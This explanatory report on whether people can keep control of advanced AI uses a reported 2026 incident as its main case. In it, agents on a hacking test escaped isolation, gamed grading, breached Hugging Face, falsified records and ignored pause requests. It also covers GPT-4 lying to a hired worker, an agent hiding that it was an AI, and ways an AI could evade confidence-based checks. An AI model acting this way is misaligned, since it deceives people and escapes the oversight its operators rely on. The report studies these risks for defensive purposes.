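The attack on Hugging Face is the best real test so far of which abilities matter. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents wrote and did, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove confidential information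 from their report.

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

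Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed a grader would also check how they had got them. About 700 agents joined in breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked. In fact the grader checked only the answers, so the agents could have got full marks without the break-in by handing in what they already had.

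The table compares the abilities on the February list, and hacking, with what the agents needed.

| Ability | Role in the break-in |
| --- | --- |
| Acting autonomously | Essential. Many agents worked for days and coordinated with hundreds of others. |
| Hacking | Essential. They found previously unknown flaws in several systems. |
| Situational awareness | Important as a motive. They knew they were taking a test but were wrong about the grading. |
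| Evading oversight | Partly needed. They escaped their isolation, but OpenAI's usual monitors were not running. |
| Deception | Minor. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records, all of them small-scale as far as the investigators could see. |
| Persuading people | Hardly needed. A few owners of private data approved requests for access. |
| Theory of mind | No clear sign that it mattered. |
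| Copying itself | Not needed. OpenAI had already started the agents. |

A large group of AI agents that could hack, persist and share what they found carried out the attack despite their disagreements, and they didn't need physical skill or much common sense to do it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

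#### How people regained control

The attack ended in stages. On July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Its security team and its own AI agents had detected the activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Other agents went on to attack OpenAI's internal network until July 19, when a security alert led the company to investigate and begin stopping the runs. OpenAI then quarantined the main model involved and paused some of its training of new models.

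People could end the attack because they had authority over the computers and accounts the agents were using. Cancelling a password or stopping a run blocks many of the agents' actions at once, and neither requires an ability that AI lacks. Luck may also have helped end the attack. If the coordinators stopped on July 12 for a reason unrelated to the attack, their stopping doesn't count as human control.

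In the control loop, people failed mainly at sensing and deciding. OpenAI had good monitoring software but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using an earlier message board, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not grasp how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Once people understood what was happening, they could still intervene.

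This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known precautions could have prevented the attack, though the evidence about those precautions comes from OpenAI. The independent investigation did not cover safeguards.

People already cannot notice such an attack without help from AI. Someone who read one of the agents' messages every 20 seconds for eight hours a day would need 49 days to read them all. People could still intervene in July, but they needed AI to find out what had happened. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

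The case is also limited as evidence, because the agents were pursuing better scores and showed no sign of trying to keep running after the test. A system trying to survive might have done much more with the access they gained. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a *deviation*, which does little harm and is easy to interrupt, from *bounded* loss of control, which is severe but still fairly easy to interrupt, and *strict* loss of control, which is severe and hard to interrupt. The July attack was probably a deviation. All four conditions for sudden loss held to some extent for several days, but the correction, though late, still worked.

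### Losing control by degrees

People could also lose control without any attack or any AI system that wants power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people.

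Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. If a quarter of the workers go on strike, it loses 20% of its revenue, so it has to listen to them. Years later, companies run almost entirely by AI provide 95% of the revenue, and taxes on work the other 5%. The same strike now costs the government about 1% of its revenue. The government no longer needs the workers' skills, even though they may be as skilled as ever.

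Each institution can also weaken people's control over the others. Companies that depend little on human workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them and on media that make the change seem natural. At every step, the people in charge may have a good reason to use AI, since it does the job better and a rival is already using it. Chin and colleagues quote a description of the end result, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

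Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that this must happen. Most do no paid work, but they have a great deal of political influence because they vote. Norway has also remained a democracy even though its government gets a large share of its income from oil and gas. So formal rights can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and pensioners' votes count because officials, judges and police respect the result. If AI did most of that work too, voters would depend on whoever controlled the AI.

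Gradual loss can also damage the control loop. Chin and colleagues report that some researchers have replaced opinion polls with AI simulations of voters, and the results reportedly strayed further from real opinion. A government that relied on such simulations could go on believing it was doing what people wanted long after it had stopped. People who use AI to make decisions for a long time may also come to defer to it too much and lose the skill to decide for themselves.

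An ability that only humans still have matters more here than in a sudden attack. If a government or an economy can't function without work that only people do, people can refuse to do it, as long as they act together. The dependence version of the argument is most plausible in this case. But in Restrepo's model, AI eventually does the essential work too.

A gradual loss of control triggers no warning like the security alert on July 19. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want ways to measure how much influence people still have. One could track, for example, how much of a government's revenue comes from human work, or how often officials overrule an AI system's advice and have their own decision carried out. Such measures would need to reveal the loss while people still had enough influence to stop it.

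## Can AI obtain the abilities it lacks?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed nothing physical, because their targets were all on computers. An AI system with bigger aims would eventually need something done that it could not do itself. It could pay people to do it, persuade them to do it, take over other people's machines, or develop the ability it lacked. A missing ability protects people only if they can block all four routes.

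### Paying people

The best-known early case dates from 2023, when the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4, then unreleased, could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4's lie worked, but it did not hire the worker by itself, because the testers had suggested using TaskRabbit and one of them operated the web browser for the model.

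AI agents can now do much more of this alone. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software post jobs, choose workers and pay them. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile only shows that somebody signed up. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who looked for work there and earned nothing. heise online's *Rent a human* found plausible jobs alongside nonsense probably meant to feed the hype, and noted that people post jobs too.

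Two studies counted the listings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the site two weeks after it opened. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined it in May, along with one listing from a rival site.

| | February | May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listings studied | 303 | 779 |
| Signs of an AI employer | 99 posted through software connections | 72 labelled as coming from an agent or bot |
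| Physical work | 14 required someone to be on site | 378 involved some action in the physical world |
| Cancelled | 50 | 404 |

Neither sign proves that an AI system acted alone, since a person can direct the software or choose the label. The 72 listings in May came from only 20 names. In February the site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no record of a hired worker. Rival sites were nearly empty. This is weak evidence that AI agents already depend on hired people.

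It is much better evidence that many people would take the work. In February, the median listing offered $25 and attracted 29 applicants. Applicants could not tell who was hiring them, because the site described the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that were posted through software.

The clearest real example is at Andon Labs, which gives AI agents businesses to run. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Another agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers. Andon Labs reports in *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* that Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that this would put them off.

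These agents still depend on people. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Its staff signed the lease and approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. The agents also struggle with many requests at once. When about 25 journalists gave one agent orders, it lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

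To block this route, workers would have to recognise harmful jobs and refuse them. A harmful job is hard to recognise when someone has divided it into innocent-looking pieces. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore argues that a marketplace's filters must consider how tasks combine. Nearly every worker would also have to refuse. If each of 29 applicants has an independent 90% chance of seeing what a job is for and turning it down, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%.

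Reporting works much better than refusing, because after one refusal there are still 28 other applicants, but one report could end the plan. If only one in ten of the people who realize what the job is for report it, the chance of at least one report is still about 94%. So marketplaces need a way for people to report jobs and someone who acts on the reports. Banks could stop suspicious payments, although RentAHuman also accepts cryptocurrency.

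### Persuading people

Persuasion would let AI get help without paying for it. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues ran an online quiz with 1,242 Americans. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them during the quiz and argued for a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding.

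Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 68% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 60% of the time when it was a human. When that answer was wrong, they still chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. The quiz tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion more closely than a debate does, because a wrong answer cost the quiz taker money. But the sums were small, the quiz takers didn't know they were giving anything up, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants without special training.

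*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a far larger study, measured how long persuasion lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The conversations moved opinions by about 9 points on average on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive setup moved them by 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. Where the researchers followed up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The study didn't include human persuaders, but conversations with AI moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a short AI-written message did.

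The researchers made a model up to 51% more persuasive by training it to persuade, but its claims also became less accurate. Developers therefore partly choose how persuasive a model is. A company could decline to train for persuasiveness and could test for it before release.

A shift in opinion doesn't show that people would obey. People risk nothing by moving a slider after a nine-minute chat, but they could lose their job or go to prison for helping an AI system against their employer or country. Other people would also argue the opposite, and the AI system would need the help to continue long after most of the measured effect had faded.

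People can also obey without being persuaded. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment, in 1963, 26 of 40 men kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum, because a man in a laboratory coat told them to. Many were visibly distressed and said they wanted to stop. People might often obey an AI system that runs their workplace just because of its position, so opinion studies could understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

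Averages also hide the few people who respond most strongly. If an AI system talks to ten million people and one in a million would do something drastic for it, it has ten helpers. To prevent this, people would have to know when they are talking to an AI, and companies would have to look for unusual requests across millions of conversations. Important decisions should also require agreement from more than one person. If AI has a 5% chance of winning over each of two officials independently, it has only a 0.25% chance of winning over both. This protection is weaker if the first official it wins over helps persuade the other.

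### Using other machines

AI that lacks a body could take over existing robots instead of building its own. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, warn that as robots spread, a software update may be enough to make millions of them serve a hostile AI. Whoever controls the update would control every robot that installs it.

Stealing a robot doesn't make it more capable, though, and household robots still fail at many ordinary chores. For now, the more important machines are those that already do a narrow job well, such as drones, self-driving cars, and the pumps and switches in a power network.

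Makers can block this route by building robots that install only software with the maker's digital signature and that have a power switch no software can override. RAND thinks existing practices could reduce the risk if companies apply them properly. Using several suppliers makes an attacker more likely to get some robots but less likely to get them all. Suppose a million robots all run one company's software, and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into it. If ten companies supply 100,000 robots each, and the attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking into each company's software, the attacker has a 40% chance of getting some robots but almost no chance of getting them all. The expected number of stolen robots is 50,000 either way. Ten suppliers are better if people can cope with losing 100,000 robots but not a million.

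### Developing the ability

Companies are already trying to give AI the abilities it lacks, so the last route doesn't require a hostile AI. Robots can't learn hand movements from text, so companies buy recordings of people. Komando (2026) reports in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* that a staffing app pays people to wear a camera while they do housework. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes a lab that repairs people's homes for free and records the work with wearable sensors. RentAHuman says it has also handled jobs that involve recording chores for robot training. Paying people for their labour can therefore also give AI developers data that may later make that labour unnecessary.

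People probably won't refuse this work, because filming oneself washing up harms nobody and one refusal makes little difference to a company that needs thousands of recordings. Only a company or a government could realistically block this route, by limiting what developers train robots to do, much as Aguirre proposes for other gaps. They would also have to act before the ability became profitable, while robots were still clumsy at tasks such as folding towels.

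People could at least notice robots getting closer to replacing them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree about how soon that will happen but largely agree on the signs. Cotra would track the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoid robots built each year. Lee would add the robots' cost and how easily people can repair them, because a robot whose elbow wears out every week can't replace a worker.

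Scaling up production alone would take years. If factories built 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million after about 13 years. Lee similarly guesses that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, and he doesn't think a good prototype exists yet.

### What AI needs people for now

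AI systems run on chips in buildings that need power and cooling. People mine the quartz for those chips, run the factories that make them, build the data centres, climb poles to replace cables and repair whatever breaks. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, though nobody has properly counted them. Lee points out that these jobs are spread around the world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machinery jams.

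Much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down either. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing, and that knowledge would disappear with them. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work it out by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

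In a January 2026 essay, Cotra proposes *self-sufficient AI* as a milestone. It means a set of AI systems, with the chips, factories, power stations and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure has to exist already, so AI that could run power stations doesn't count if people still run them all. She expects a short gap, perhaps a couple of years, between AI being able to run this infrastructure and actually running it, because the AI industry is eager to automate itself.

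Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. The record of robots so far fits Lee's view better. He points to a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't done so. But those robots, like self-driving cars, were mostly developed before AI could do much of the engineering. Cotra also thinks very capable AI might do without robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do, though nobody has a good way to estimate how likely that is.

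This dependence also protects people more if a refusal would take effect quickly. Cutting off the electricity would stop a data centre within hours or days, once its backup supply ran out. But hospitals and water pumps use the same electricity, so people would need to be able to cut off the data centres separately. Refusing to make new chips would work far more slowly. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 35% would still be running after ten years, and better software could let AI do more with each one.

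### Needing people and obeying them

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three RAND researchers asked whether AI could kill everyone. Their hypothesis was that no scenario would conclusively show such a threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if AI launched every warhead in the world. But it could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases or the large-scale release of extremely powerful greenhouse gases.

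Each scenario would be immensely difficult to carry out, and the team concluded that AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people once society began to collapse

The last requirement is a version of Cotra's self-sufficiency, and it is a real reason to think that AI could not wipe out humanity today. Meeting the third can make up for missing physical abilities, but only while the helpers are alive, so AI that still needed people would destroy itself by killing them all.

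AI might still be able to rule the people it depends on. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that once AI is in control, it can make people do the work it needs, and it would be in no hurry. Cotra likewise thinks AI could take over and keep control while still depending on people for essential physical tasks. Both points concern what happens after people lose control, so they don't show that AI could gain it, only that the danger could begin before AI is self-sufficient.

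Lee describes a possible world in which AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing head cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people. It would take tens of millions of workers, though, and he hopes they would not put up with it.

Rulers have always depended on workers. Stalin could not have dug the coal or driven the trains himself, but this gave a Soviet miner almost no influence over him. A miner who refused to work would go to prison, and someone else would dig. Workers acting together can sometimes stop a would-be ruler. When right-wing soldiers seized Berlin in March 1920, a general strike shut down transport, gas and electricity, and civil servants refused to carry out orders. The coup collapsed within days. But those workers had unions that could call a strike quickly, and the coup's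 leaders could neither replace them nor read their messages, whereas AI in power might be able to do both.

The number of people AI needs also matters, because a small group is easier to bribe or threaten. Cotra expects the danger to grow as the number falls from tens of millions to thousands or hundreds. At that point, AI could get by with a few willing collaborators and some prisoners.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many humans belong to *decisive coalitions*, meaning groups that can settle a decision by themselves. On a committee of nine where five votes are enough, five people can still get their way by agreeing if AI systems hold the other four seats. If AI systems gain a fifth seat, they can settle every vote, even if the four remaining people do all the physical work. Counting the people AI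 needs would therefore not show who makes the decisions. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations check whether they could return decisions to people, which requires keeping staff who still know how to make them.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes taken power while depending on the people they defeated. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, discusses three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515.

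Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors' technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not hugely better. The conquistadors began with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked and fought among themselves. They got what they lacked from local people. Cortés could not speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, and relied on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who could. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, gave him food, shelter and most of his army. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system with modest advantages might take over in a similar way.

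Disease is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's argument. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the previous emperor and his heir, whose deaths led to the civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because the people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. But Afonso only took ports that ships could supply and defend, which is much less than conquering India.

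Luck matters too. These three are famous because they won, and as with the Mamluks, the successes alone don't show how often a small force wins. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. A single AI system that tried something similar might well fail as Narváez did. Many attempts by many systems would be more worrying, unless early failures led people to improve their defences.

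The historian Matthew Restall makes a deeper objection in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), arguing that the usual story gives the Spaniards far too much credit. Their local allies greatly outnumbered them and fought for reasons of their own. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and from their point of view they used Cortés at least as much as he used them. On this reading, the fall of the Aztec capital was largely a war between local powers that a small group of foreigners joined.

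This weakens the claim that a few clever outsiders can beat a whole society, but it makes the example more relevant to AI. An AI system would not have to overcome a united humanity if one country or company wanted its help against another. Tlaxcala won the war it wanted to fight and received privileges such as relief from some taxes, but then spent three centuries under Spanish rule. To avoid Spanish rule, the Tlaxcalans would have had to refuse Cortés's help against an enemy they had fought for decades, when he had only a few hundred men and did not look like the greater danger.

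## Do human strengths still help once AI is ahead?

The Tlaxcalans did not see where Cortés's help would lead, which is a reason to doubt the checking version of the argument. That version assumes that people can spot the danger in an AI system's plans by using common sense or knowledge the system lacks.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on teams of people and AI. When the AI is better at the task than the person, giving the person the final say usually produces worse results than the AI alone. People still help in some arrangements, especially when they judge only the cases in which the AI has low confidence. A human check can be worth having even if it lowers average accuracy, because control depends more on catching rare disasters.

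### Teams in which AI is the stronger member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together.

A team can beat the person without beating the AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, express the difference in two formulas, where P is performance, H is the human and A is the AI:

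augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Complementarity requires synergy above zero. The table gives the average results that Vaccaro and colleagues found, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference |
| --- | --- |
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
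| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

One group of researchers used the same experimental design on two tasks and found that human input lowered the AI's accuracy on one and raised it on the other. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and the AI managed 73%. With the AI's advice, people reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept the advice every time. On bird photographs, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 90%.

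Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision. Having the AI explain its answer or state its confidence made no significant difference.

Human judgement helped most where people were already ahead of AI. This counts against the checking version of the argument, which needs human judgement to help where AI is ahead.

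The experiments are dated, since none of them used AI from the past three years. They also leave out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, such as the chores the home robot NEO completes with a remote expert. Most asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. On tasks where people create something, such as writing, the average effect was +0.19, but that average comes from only 34 effects and could be due to chance. More recent work helps explain the losses and shows one way to avoid them.

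### Why a second opinion can hurt

If a doctor thinks she sees a tumour on an X-ray and an AI system looking at the same X-ray agrees, she may become much more confident, even though she is counting the same evidence twice.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this mistake into a model. A person and an AI each hold some clues about an unknown quantity and average them. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. When the person combines the AI's estimate with her own, she treats every clue as new. The expected squared errors are

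person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τₕ)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τₐ)

person with the AI's advice: 1/T + 2λτₐ/T², where T = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ

Here τₕ and τₐ measure how much information the person and the AI have, and τ₀ is what anyone would know beforehand. The term with λ is the cost of the overlap. If τ₀ and τₕ are both 1, the formulas give these results:

| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | AI's information, compared with the person's, at which the team does best |
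| --- | --- |
| 25% | Up to 2.56 times |
| 45% | Up to 1.55 times |
| 60% | 0.40 to 1.21 times |
| 75% or more | Never |

With low overlap, the human-AI team performs best until the AI is well ahead. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, and the team performs best only in a narrow range of AI ability. With high overlap, the team never performs best, so the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

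A person can start to make the AI's estimates worse while she still knows things it doesn't. Suppose the AI has three times as much information as she does and the overlap between their information is 25%, so a quarter of her clues are ones the AI lacks. The AI's error is 0.25 alone and 0.26 once she combines its estimate with hers. If she allowed correctly for the overlap, the error would fall to 0.245. Her knowledge could therefore help, but she loses more accuracy by misusing the AI's advice than her knowledge adds.

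Amin and colleagues conclude that leaving the decision to AI eventually becomes best if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. Their assumptions allow an exception, because the AI can use only the clues it has access to and may run out of them before it reaches that point. With 25% overlap, a person would keep helping an AI that could never get more than twice her information. Human advantages that come from access, such as having examined the patient in person, may therefore last longer than advantages in skill. But they last only while AI lacks the same access, which it could gain through a camera or a hired helper.

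### Knowing something without knowing when it matters

The same problem appears in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a clerk and an AI each decide whether 1,000 invoices are genuine. The AI is right about 900 and the clerk about 750. Because she has met many of the suppliers, she is right about 40 of the 100 invoices that the AI gets wrong, but she is wrong about 190 of the 900 that it gets right. They disagree about 230 invoices, and the number of correct final decisions depends on how she handles those.

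| What the clerk does when they disagree | Invoices judged correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 900 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 750 |
| Tosses a coin | 825 |
| Always knows which of them is right | 940 |

Her knowledge could increase the number of correct invoices by 40, but only if she can tell when to use it. She will do more good than harm only if she is at least 4.75 times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right.

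Knowing when to overrule the AI gets harder as it improves. Suppose it now gets 980 of 1,000 invoices right, and the clerk gets 8 of the other 20 right, the same 40% as before. She gets 238 wrong that the AI gets right. To correct as many errors as she introduces, she would have to be about 30 times as likely to overrule it on those 8 as on the 238, although her knowledge of the suppliers hasn't changed.

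### What happened in chess

Chess players have been through this whole process. Former world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had strong computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributes their win to their skill at directing the programs, which made up for their weaker chess.

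*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) says that human-computer teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* found more mixed results when it used a stronger program from 2013 to assess about 850 performances by teams and as many by computers. Teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for choosing the same moves as the stronger program, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes.

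The teams' lead, if they had one, did not last. In a 2017 tournament, a program playing alone came first, and the best human-computer team came third. Correspondence chess, in which players may use computers and think about a move for days, changed even more. In the essay *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player recalls winning a 1996 event with nine more wins than losses, when computers were still too weak to matter much. By one count, the world championship final that began in 2022 produced 126 draws and no wins.

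In those drawn games, no player could add enough to beat another player with a strong computer. The draws aren't evidence that people made the computers worse, because perfect play on both sides may well lead to a draw. Chess may leave very little room for anyone to improve on today's programs.

As the programs improved, the useful human skills changed. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a study of tournaments in which ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once players had strong programs, and skill at choosing and tuning the programs began to matter. Software then took over some of that work too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten chess programs and switches to another when one gets stuck. The combined system played better than AlphaZero, one of the programs it combines.

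*Modeling the Centaur* suggests why people stopped adding strength to human-computer chess teams. It simulated such teams by pairing a program that imitates human players with a much stronger one, and a selector chose which program's move to play. An ideal selector could have gained a lot by sometimes choosing the weaker program's move. But a chess expert could identify only a small part of those opportunities, and extra expertise soon stopped helping.

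Ciancarini and Pareschi call a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel", because the person has few chances to improve the machine's choice and many to make it worse. They think people can still be valuable at a higher level, by setting objectives and handling exceptions. People can also learn from the machines. In one experiment, four elite grandmasters did better at chess after studying ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero.

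Chess is weak evidence about this higher level because its rules fix the goal. People know that a chess program is trying to win, but they have to ask what a more general AI system is trying to do. The owner of a chess program can also switch it off, however badly the owner plays. The teams' decline is therefore good evidence that human advice can become worthless, but not that people lose their authority when it does.

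### A cancer trial without an AI-only group

In a recent Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the usual method of having two radiologists read each scan without AI. The two groups had the same rate of false alarms (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

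In the trial's AI group, the software sorted scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two and helped radiologists find suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial is much more realistic than most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. Its result matters for patients because, of every 1,000 women with cancer, screening with AI would find about 67 more than screening without AI.

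But no group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial shows augmentation but can't show synergy. Without the radiologists, the AI might have missed many cancers, or it might have done better. Hospitals have good reasons not to test AI alone on patients yet, including uncertainty about who would be responsible for a missed cancer. But the argument about control depends on how AI alone compares with AI and radiologists together.

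### Judging the cases AI is unsure about

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, did test AI alone. People and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual errors. This directly tests the checking version, since developers use such judgements to train and monitor their models.

The AI checker searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or less, the researchers used the human majority verdict instead.

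| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences went to people. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, even though the AI was much better overall. The final arrangement made about 29% fewer errors than the AI alone. People therefore complemented a stronger AI without having to work out for themselves when to trust it.

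People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and less when they saw only search results and quotations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), whose safety methods include this kind of AI assistance, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

The evidence also stopped helping people as they got better with practice, and the more leading kinds of help made them do worse. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a moving target. The participants were online workers with no special training in fact-checking, so professionals might do better, but they might also gain less from the AI's help.

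The biggest weakness for control is that people saw only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence. By the study's figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences that people never saw. This arrangement works well when the AI is unsure and reports it honestly, but much less well when the AI is confidently wrong. An AI could also deliberately avoid checks by reporting high confidence. The software in the Swedish trial also decided where radiologists spent more of their time, though nobody suspects it of hiding anything.

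Random checks would help people catch harmful answers that an AI system hides among those it gives with high confidence. Suppose there are 20 such answers. If people check a random tenth of the high-confidence answers and recognise half of the harmful ones they see, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one. The system can't reduce that chance by lying about its confidence, but it could by making the harmful answers harder to recognise, so the human ability to recognise harm still matters.

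### Checks that are worth their mistakes

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a safety check, because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 plans, of which 10 are dangerous. A reviewer stops 4 of the dangerous plans and mistakenly stops 198 of the 990 safe ones, so she is right about 796 plans. If she approved everything, she would be right about 990, but the 4 dangerous plans she stopped would go ahead.

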